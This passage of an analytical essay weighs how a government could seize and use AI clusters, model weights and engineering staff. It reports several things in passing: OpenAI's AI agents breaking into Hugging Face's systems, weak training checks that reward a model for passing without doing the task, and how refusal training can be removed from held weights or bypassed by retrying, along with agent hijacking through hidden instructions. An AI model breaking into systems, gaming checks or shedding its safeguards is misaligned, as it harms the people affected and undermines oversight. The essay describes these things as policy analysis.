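Even with full access, a team can struggle to move its work to an unfamiliar chip. After the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's systems, according to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times report that cites three people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips, and delayed the release.

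The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that DeepSeek's team couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site to help. A summary posted on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips*, lists the complaints as unstable chips, slower connections between them and software inferior to Nvidia's, and gives the training trouble as the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned May launch. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference. All of these accounts rely on one Financial Times report, which cites unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another.

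If the report is right, DeepSeek failed under better conditions than a requisitioning government could expect. Its engineers were among the best in China, nobody was withholding passwords, and the chip's maker was there to help. But they had at most about seven months, and might have succeeded with more time. Some of their difficulties also came from the hardware, and a government seizing Nvidia or Google chips wouldn't face those in the same form.

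Huawei's own researchers had reported in May 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei sells the chips and wants customers to believe this. But if the claim is true, people who knew the chips' software very well could train a large model on them, and part of what DeepSeek lacked was experience that a few months of help couldn't supply.

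The division between training and inference persisted after the episode. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, software for running the model on Huawei's chips was available the same day. Inference was easier to move because the model already existed, and a team could check the new chips' answers against those from the old ones. A long training run has no correct results to check against, so a small numerical error can go unnoticed for days.

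A government whose specialists have worked only on Nvidia chips would have a similar problem with a seized TPU cluster, and it wouldn't have Google's engineers to ask. It would do better to take Nvidia machines, even if they were older or fewer.

### The lease of Colossus 1

A large AI cluster seldom gets a new user all at once, but Colossus 1 did in 2026. SpaceX had acquired the cluster along with xAI, which makes the Grok models. In May, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic, a direct competitor, use the whole site. Anthropic announced that it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, "within the month".

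Anthropic did not take over the data centre. SpaceX's share-sale prospectus, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), describes the contracts as "Cloud Services Agreements" that give outside customers access to compute. Epoch AI's data-centre directory entry *Colossus 1* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. Under such contracts, the supplier normally remains responsible for the building, repairs and management network. The companies' statements don't specify who holds which administrator accounts, but SpaceX evidently went on running the site.

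Anthropic said in its announcement that the purpose was to add capacity for subscribers to its paid plans, Claude Pro and Claude Max. That means inference, mostly on models Anthropic already had.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic got all the GPUs on time. It raised its usage limits on the day of the announcement, but that isn't evidence that the GPUs had arrived. According to SpaceX's prospectus, filed on 20 May, capacity would build up through May and June at a reduced fee, after which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month. By then the agreements also covered Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site. Tom Brown of Anthropic wrote in a post, reproduced in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, that the company would be adding capacity there throughout June. So the later part of the build-up may not have involved Colossus 1.

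Epoch AI listed Colossus 1 as operational and in use by Anthropic on 16 June, but did not say how many GPUs had been handed over. In July, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) also described the site as selling compute to Anthropic. These sources do not give the date when the last GPU was delivered. The record shows at most that Anthropic was using the site within about six weeks, and that both companies expected to finish the build-up by the end of June.

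Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX later grew to as much as $120.5 billion, and it expects delivery of all the capacity by December 2026, according to its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That date applies to a much larger set of agreements, so it doesn't mean that Colossus 1 was late. SpaceX's AI division took in about $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. A customer whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue, so by then SpaceX was clearly delivering a great deal of working compute.

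### Did mixed chips make Colossus 1 hard to train on?

A common explanation for the lease is that SpaceX's own teams couldn't use the site properly. Tom's Hardware bases its version on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which counted roughly 150,000 H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. These are different generations of Nvidia hardware. In training, every chip normally has to finish a step before the next can begin, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones. Inference avoids this problem because it runs separate copies of the model.

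Tom's Hardware attributes a utilisation rate of only 11 percent to this mismatch. But Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, which credits the figure to the news site The Information, applies it to all of the company's chips and cautions that the cause is unclear. An analyst at PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 had more capacity than Grok's users needed.

Mixed chips are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI estimates that the site has as much computing power as 276,000 H100s. If faster chips had to wait for slower ones, so that all of the roughly 220,000 chips ran at the speed of an H100, the site would lose about a fifth of that power. This would reduce utilisation from the 40 percent typical of Meta and Google to about 32 percent, still far above 11 percent. Mixing generations also complicates the software, so the true loss could be larger. But an operator could avoid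 most of the waiting by giving each type of chip its own job, and the H100s alone would make a cluster of 150,000.

*SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter, gives a more specific account. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses, but there were delays on the links between Colossus 1 and two sites more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment made them worse. Colossus 1's mix of chips also complicated the work, since the other two sites were more uniform. SpaceX decided that Colossus 1 would be worth more to other customers. It didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

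In this account, the main difficulty was connecting Colossus 1 to other sites, so the cluster may still have been able to train a model by itself. Later headlines left out that distinction. For example, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) retold the Bloomberg story under a headline about SpaceX being unable to make the data centre work for Grok. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk's explanation that training had already moved to Colossus 2. He was about to sell shares in the company, so he had reason to leave out any trouble. These accounts could all be partly true.

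It is reasonably certain that Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips, and this plausibly hindered training, though no public evidence shows that it made training impossible. A government that seized such a site would face the same limits whether or not the owner cooperated. If SpaceX, with its own staff and passwords, gave up on linking several clusters into one, a government would be unwise to plan on doing so with seized clusters.

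### Willing and unwilling owners

The lease supports jhallard's view that a competing laboratory would immediately know how to use another company's GPUs. Anthropic brought its own models and engineers and was serving customers from a rival's cluster within weeks. As far as the companies' statements show, it did not need any of the software xAI had written to train Grok. This is the best available evidence for the view that chips are the scarce part.

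But SpaceX supplied everything that an unwilling owner would withhold. It kept the power, cooling and network running, gave Anthropic's staff access and could call on the manufacturers for support. The lease therefore tested only the last stage of a takeover, in which a capable team runs its own jobs on machines that already work. Anthropic had also run its models on rented Nvidia GPUs before. A government would need a similarly skilled team, and few governments employ one.

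SpaceX had strong reasons to make the handover go well. The contract was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. An owner facing seizure might expect compensation, but would have no comparable reason to help the new operator succeed.

The use was also an easy one, because inference can tolerate slow chips and poor links between sites, and training often can't. But *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that another SpaceX customer, the programming-tool maker Cursor, did part of the training for its Composer model on Colossus 2. It also reports that SpaceX promised Reflection AI, which builds open models, immediate access to newer chips there. Outsiders can therefore train on someone else's cluster, but in these cases too the owner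 runs it.

If the owner of a site the size of Colossus 1 refused to cooperate, the crew would also have to regain control of the servers, rebuild the network settings and test a fresh installation. Regaining control of the servers might take 50 technicians three and a half weeks of hands-on work, if the manufacturers helped. The other steps might take a few more weeks for inference, and longer for a large training run. These are guesses, and the lease can't be used to check them because SpaceX never locked anyone out.

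The lease also shows how a government could avoid the problem. It could take the place of a tenant like Anthropic and leave the owner running the site, which would give it compute without the work of regaining control. But it would depend on the owner every day. Either party to the original agreements could leave with 90 days' notice, and Musk has said that SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight, as Ludlow reports. An owner acting in bad faith could withdraw the government's accounts in minutes, without notice.

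## Models, data and training methods

Once the servers work, a government still needs a model to run on them. It can download an open-weight model without anyone's help. If it got hold of the owner's weights, it could run the owner's model instead. With enough time and skill, it could train a model of its own.

### What a government could download

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open one does now. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between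 OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

The four-month lag is based on a lenient standard for the open models. Test scores depend partly on chance, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

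The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work less well than they should.

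Other measurements of the lag range from two to eight months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well in CAISI's tests as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest and most recent lag, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. On that index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1's release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out in the month since.

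*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber work, which interests governments more than most uses. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

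| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks only | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
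| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 6 months |

The lag on cyber tasks hasn't closed since AISI's test. Barry tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in October and reported the result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI also cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 didn't repeat them, and it did significantly worse than the newest closed models in a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

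A model's country of origin may matter as much as its score. An American government that wouldn't run a Chinese model would have to accept Amazon's Ergo, whose lag is nearly twice that of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies also may not keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes an estimate that their lag could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts their access to rented chips and American laboratories make it harder to learn from American models' answers.

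### Running the owner's model

If the owner's drives are unencrypted, or the government has the key, it can read the model's weights files. A weights file is a long list of numbers in labelled blocks. To use it, a program needs the model's architecture, meaning how the blocks connect and in what order to do the arithmetic. Public inference programs such as vLLM include this information for the well-known open models, but for a closed model it is in the owner's private code.

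An experienced team could work out some of the architecture from the names and sizes of the blocks. But if the team made small mistakes, the model might still produce fluent answers that were slightly worse than they should be, and the team would have trouble noticing without earlier results to compare.

The government would therefore want other files besides the weights. The tokeniser cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads. The inference code does the arithmetic, and the model's documentation gives the developer's format for questions and the settings that work best. A model that carries out long tasks also needs software that executes its commands, such as those to search files or run programs.

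A site that was serving customers must have had most of these files, because it needed them to answer requests. This complicates the plan to wipe the whole cluster early and reinstall it, which would erase the inference code along with the owner's passwords. If the crew can still read the drives, it should copy everything off them first.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests, which makes the refusals part of the weights. jhallard imagines the Pentagon obtaining Anthropic's latest model and finding that it won't help with automated targeting or sort intercepted emails that might belong to Americans. Removing a separate filter program would not stop these refusals, because the model itself produces them. In his story the government has to demand a retrained version from Anthropic, which leads to a legal fight over whether it can compel the company to provide one.

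But a government that held the weights could try the retraining itself. According to AISI, anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, AISI got past the refusal just by repeating the attempt a few times. So jhallard's scenario better describes a government that has access to a model through its developer than one that holds the weights.

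AISI's finding may not hold for every closed model, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused little to begin with. The fictional laboratory in jhallard's story argues that nobody fully understands how a model's ability and its restraint depend on each other, and that a clumsy attempt to remove one could damage the other. The government would need good tests to detect such damage.

Open models present this problem less often, but weak safeguards also expose the user to attack. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than comparable American models. CAISI also tested for agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page make an AI system work for an attacker. It found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust than other Chinese open models, but a government would have to repeat such tests on its own set-up before letting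 any model read hostile material.

Even a model that worked perfectly on the day of the seizure would need retraining later. It would contain no information about events after its training data ended, although software can supply newer documents with each question. To improve its skills, a team has to do more post-training, the stage after the main training run in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

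Post-training can improve a model a lot without a new main training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. The two releases were about two months apart. But Z.ai had its own staff, training tasks and tests, and a government that seized a model might get the weights without any of these.

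A government could also use a seized model for distillation, which means training a model on the answers or reasoning of a stronger one. Closed laboratories try to stop outsiders from doing this, for example by hiding their models' reasoning, but these defences work only while the laboratory controls access. A government with the weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed and use them to improve an open model whose code it already had.

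### What published training recipes leave out

Developers of open-weight models often publish long technical reports, and a competent team could learn most of the method from them. The reports normally describe the architecture, the number of chips and the main settings for both pretraining, which is the main training run, and post-training. Post-training uses example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success.

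Papers describing how models were trained usually omit the training data. Meta's Llama 3 paper explains how its team removed duplicate pages and used rules and classifiers to discard poor text, but Meta didn't publish the remaining text. A government could download web pages from public archives and build similar filters. It would then have to decide how strict to make the filters and how much computer code, mathematics and foreign-language text to include, and each decision would affect what the finished model can do. K2, an open model trained on 480 GPUs (and unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2), is an exception, because its developers released its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. This is a far more complete recipe, but K2 is much smaller than today's leading models.

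Published rules can also be out of date. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and pretraining takes about six operations for each weight and each token:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

In 2022 Google's DeepMind laboratory published the Chinchilla study, named after its model, on how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. It found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per weight. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models use 20 times that ratio, or about 400 tokens per weight. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and the 400 figure counts only those. One reason for the higher ratio is that a smaller model costs less to run after training, which the 2022 ratio does not take into account.

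For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the 2022 rule gives a model of about 2 trillion weights trained on 41 trillion tokens of text. The newer ratio gives about 460 billion weights and 183 trillion tokens, about twelve times as much text as Llama 3 used. The actual text requirement would be lower, since part of a modern run goes to reinforcement learning, which the rule doesn't cover. But a government with enough chips for such a run could still lack enough good text.

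Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of material. Each task comes with an environment, which is software where the model can act and a program can check the result. For a programming task, this might be a program with a bug and tests that pass once the bug is fixed. Developers commonly explain the learning algorithm in their papers but keep most of the environments private. This omission matters because much of a model's progress can come from post-training, as GLM-5.3 shows. A team can write its own environments, but it needs a great many, and a badly written check will reward the model for passing without completing the task.

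A laboratory with customers also has training data that nobody else can download. jhallard describes how users' corrections, preferences and unusual requests go straight into the training of the next model. A government that switched off the services on a seized cluster to free its chips would get no more of this data, and the existing records might be stored elsewhere.

A government could easily underestimate the difficulty of evaluating its model. Dozens of public tests can be downloaded, but a model can do well on them because its training data contained similar questions. Differences between open models' results on public and private tests suggest that this already happens to experienced developers. A government working from published recipes would probably use the same public tests and so overrate its model. It would need private tests written for its purpose by people who know the subject.

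Finally, reports describe the run that worked. They may mention crashes and broken chips, but they seldom record every setting the team tried and abandoned. Even the leading laboratories work partly by trial and error, as jhallard describes, so a new team without that record would repeat some of the failed attempts. When a run disappoints, the team also has to work out whether the data, the settings or the hardware is at fault. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips shows that even an excellent team can lose months to such problems.

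### How long a training run takes

A simple calculation gives the minimum time for one run:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each achieving 35 percent of a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes 14.3 million seconds, or 165 days. The rated speed is about that of an Nvidia H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

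This assumes that the cluster never stops. If the 35 percent applies only while the job is running, interruptions would lengthen the run. If the cluster did useful work 80 percent of the time, as Meta's did in tests with 98,000 GPUs, the run would take 207 days. At the 44 percent that Meta would otherwise have got at that scale, it would take just over a year. A crew that needed an hour for each restart, and so got useful work only 15 percent of the time, would need about three years and would do better to train a smaller model.

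The calculation also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. If the team found a serious mistake halfway through and had to start again, it would lose 83 days of computing even on a perfect cluster. Preliminary experiments need additional computing, and the cluster can't run them at full speed during the main run.

Not every good model needs so much computation. Epoch AI publishes estimates for many models, and three of them ended up with nearly the same score on its index:

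| Model | Estimated training operations | Score | Time on the same 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | 165 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | 22 days |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | 2 days |

Epoch AI calls the estimates of training computation for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the one for Kimi K2.5 likely. Even if the estimates are off by several times, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score about six months later with a small fraction of the computation. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take only 19 days on 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size fails much less often than a larger one, and a government could obtain it more easily.

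Moonshot's low use of computation is encouraging for a government with few chips, but it depended on good data and methods, which the government would not get by seizing a data center. Moonshot may also have had help from other companies' models. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, although several of them deny it. A newcomer with the same chips probably couldn't train an equal model in the same time.

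Loading a finished model is a much smaller job. Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model of its time, has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and would take 37 minutes to download at 10 gigabits a second, or about six hours at 1 gigabit a second.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640. Five servers could just hold the weights, and eight would leave room for the calculations. If each of the eight read its share at 2 gigabytes a second, the model would load in about three minutes. Servers that had loaded it could then copy it to others, doubling the number of copies each time. A site the size of Colossus 1 could hold roughly 3,400 copies, which would take twelve doublings, so filling it might take about another 40 minutes.

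These figures are calculated from round numbers, and a real crew would spend much longer on testing than on copying. Even if the work took two weeks, the government would have a model in use about five months before the training run could finish.

### How quickly a seized model loses value

jhallard calls a seized model a depreciating asset. In his scenario, other closed models overtake it within a quarter, and within a year it risks falling behind what capable hobbyists can run on their own machines.

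Results from autumn 2026 support the claim about closed models. Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September and scored 166 on Epoch AI's index. By 23 October, two other closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were tied for first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed model's score had risen eight points above Fable 5.1's in about ten weeks, which equals the gap between closed and open models in the spring.

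By Raschka's measure, the freely downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Fable 5.1 after 64 days. Slower estimates put the lag at six to eight months. On either estimate, a government that seized the best model available could expect to download a similar one within a year.

The part of the argument about hobbyists is weaker, because today's leading open models are much too large for a consumer's GPU. Running Kimi K3 at full size takes several servers, so a government with a seized cluster would still have an advantage over a hobbyist with the same weights. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's GPU matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

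A seized model might also start further ahead than these figures suggest. The figures compare models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If the owner's storage held an unreleased model, the government would gain that extra lead too.

A model keeps its abilities when newer models overtake it, and for many purposes its rank is unimportant. If it can translate documents or sort applications well enough in March, it can do so in December. Even open models are now good enough for a wide range of work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other extended tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They contrast these models with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which in their view nobody used for economically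 valuable work.

An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models eventually to handle 95 percent of companies' requests, though this is a guess by someone with money in the industry. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Similarly, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheapest model also got less far.

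An older model can help in an emergency. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because attackers change their methods faster than organisations such as hospitals can respond.

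jhallard's argument is strongest where an opponent has a newer model. He names cyberwarfare and scenario planning as fields in which small advantages compound quickly. Here a seized closed model would be worth having, since the best open models are months behind, but its lead would also expire soonest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as Axios reports. Amodei sells the leading models and has reason to stress their lead, but his range overlaps with the longer lags in the independent tests.

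A seized model's useful lead over open models is shorter than the lag between them, because the government first has to get the seized model working. If open models are six months behind and the government's team needs two months to rebuild the inference software and test the results, the government has a better model than it could download for four months. If open models are only two months behind, it gets no lead, and it would have done as well to load an open model on the first day and wait for a better one.

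A government could renew its lead by also taking the owner's next model, but only if the owner makes one. A laboratory that has lost its cluster has less compute to train a new model, and it expects to lose that model too.

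## Who could replace the owner's engineers

A government that has the machines, the passwords and a model still needs people to run them. Some of the owner's staff do work that tens of thousands of other people could do, while others do work that only a few hundred could. Whether a writer thinks requisition would be easy or hopeless depends a good deal on which staff they have in mind.

### Four groups of staff

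Site technicians are the easiest to replace, because other data centres employ people with the same skills. Someone who has maintained chillers or servers elsewhere could be useful within days or weeks.

Cluster and network engineers install the servers' software, run the scheduler, tune the network and control who can log in. CASC (2026), a coalition of American academic computing centres, told Argonne National Laboratory that such services determine whether a researcher can use a machine at all. CASC had an interest in saying so, because it was offering Argonne its members' help, but the lapsed licences on Lablup's cluster support the claim.

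Companies seldom publish how many such engineers a site has, so this is a rough estimate. If a site needs one specialist on duty at all times for each of five areas (the network, storage, the scheduler, accounts and security, and faulty chips), and each post takes four people to cover, it needs 20 engineers, or perhaps 30 with supervisors and holidays. An engineer who had run a similar cluster would know the tools, but would probably need a few weeks to learn the new site's cabling, settings and list of unreliable machines.

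Training-systems engineers write the software that divides a model among thousands of chips, saves its progress and restarts it after a failure. A record-sized training run can take most of a company's effort. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to a speaker in podcast extracts in Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained the model on precisely the same software as GPT-4 (Lockwood, *GPT-4.5*). The run was spread over more than one cluster, and the team had to change how the software kept track of its state.

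In the same podcast Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of the run, estimated that five to ten people could now rebuild GPT-4. That would take fewer people than the run did because GPT-4 was two years old, and OpenAI had better software by then and remembered how it had built the model. A government working from published methods would need a team somewhere between the two in size. A few dozen good people might be enough to train something like an existing open model, but a government is very unlikely to find several hundred at short notice for a record-sized run.

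Even experts can need a long time to adapt to unfamiliar chips, as DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's hardware showed. For engineers who already knew Nvidia's chips, one to three months seems a fair guess.

The scarcest people are those who decide what to train and how, and who work out what went wrong when a run performs poorly. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects a "medium-sized handful of people" to make the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence. Brookings' *Researchers united* repeats an unnamed technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. Neither figure is a count, and Altman was explaining why companies offer such enormous pay.

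jhallard gives reasons why one of these researchers cannot simply stand in for another. Their expertise is divided among fields such as model architecture, reinforcement learning and numerical stability. He thinks a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. He also thinks that good teams depend on a particular mix of people. Meta hired leading researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and when he wrote, early in 2026, it had not regained a place beside the top American laboratories.

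Some of this tacit knowledge spreads anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own. Epoch AI suggests that rivals learn from a breakthrough what is possible and put effort into it, and that methods also spread between companies through gossip and job changes.

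This is some evidence that outsiders can learn what the owner's researchers know. But AlphaFold 2 took far less computation than a frontier language model, and the people who copied it were specialists in the same problem. Seven months is also about as long as a government might have to wait for an equivalent open-weight model.

| Group | People for one large project | Time for an experienced newcomer | Where to find replacements |
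|---|---|---|---|
| Site technicians | About 50 to several hundred | Days to weeks | Other data centres and maintenance firms |
| Cluster and network engineers | About 20 to 30 per site | A few weeks | National laboratories, cloud companies, manufacturers |
| Training-systems engineers | Under ten to repeat an old run with the company's own software; a few dozen without it; far more for a record run | One to three months, longer on unfamiliar chips | Rival AI companies, some cloud and chip companies |
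| Researchers who choose and rescue runs | Perhaps a few dozen | Many months | Rival AI companies |

These are rough guesses, except for the range for site technicians and Paino's estimate. A government that only wanted to run an existing model could manage with the first two groups and a few people who know inference software.

### What the national laboratories have run

In the United States, the government's first source of cluster engineers would be the Department of Energy's national laboratories. They had three of the top five supercomputers in the November 2026 Top500 ranking, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. Two of the three, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, have roughly 38,000 and 64,000 GPUs. Other governments have cluster engineers too. China's LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, ranked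 first, and Europe's JUPITER Booster ranked fifth.

The American laboratories' machines for AI are newer and smaller. Lux, which opened to users at Oak Ridge in November, has just over 4,000 AMD GPUs, less than a fiftieth of the number at Colossus 1. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that the laboratory's computing centre operates Lux, while AMD supplied nearly everything inside it, including the software that programs use to run on its chips, and paid part of the cost. Lux opened a little over a year after the agreement to build it. It offers both Slurm and Kubernetes, so Oak Ridge's staff are gaining practice in running training jobs and AI services on one machine, as AI companies do.

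Two much bigger systems, Equinox and Solstice, were still being planned in June 2026, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Nvidia and Oracle are helping to build Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, for delivery in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000. In his notes on Solstice, Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for it, where it would be built and what research it was for. He thought Equinox would be an Oracle cloud region inside Argonne's data centre, which would leave much of the work to Oracle.

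In July Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help it build and use a centre on the scale of 100,000 GPUs. Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026) reports that the laboratory considered a long-term private partner necessary for deploying the machine. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) adds that it also invited offers of operations support and training. Argonne sought this help partly for the money, because the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment. But although it already runs Aurora, it was not proposing to run a machine one and a half times as large by itself.

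Los Alamos also builds supercomputers with manufacturers. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build two there, Mission and Vision, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reports that their full deployment is planned for 2027 and 2028.

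The laboratories have much less experience of training large models. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood wrote in 2024 that he would love to see one of their top-ten machines train a trillion-parameter model to completion, and not just for the few steps needed to write a paper. Los Alamos's work with o3 is not an example, because OpenAI had already trained the model, and Lux has barely opened. The laboratories are gaining experience, though. Staff at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility help lead a Department of Energy effort to develop AI models for science, according to the facility's *Genesis Mission*.

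That effort belongs to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in research. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that even there, the laboratories contribute facilities and scientific expertise while industry contributes computing platforms, models and engineers. If a government seized an unwilling AI company's cluster, government laboratories could supply people to run the machines, but frontier training would require them to do work they normally leave to industry.

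### Lockwood's argument about recruitment

A government could try to hire the missing people. Lockwood, who worked at one of the Department of Energy's computing centres before joining Microsoft, thinks hiring is the biggest obstacle to any public AI programme. He was criticising a 2024 report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, which proposed that the government build its own AI systems, from chips to applications. According to the report, a "mission-driven" staff would probably cost less than industry's, and in-house experts might help the government better judge what contractors sell it.

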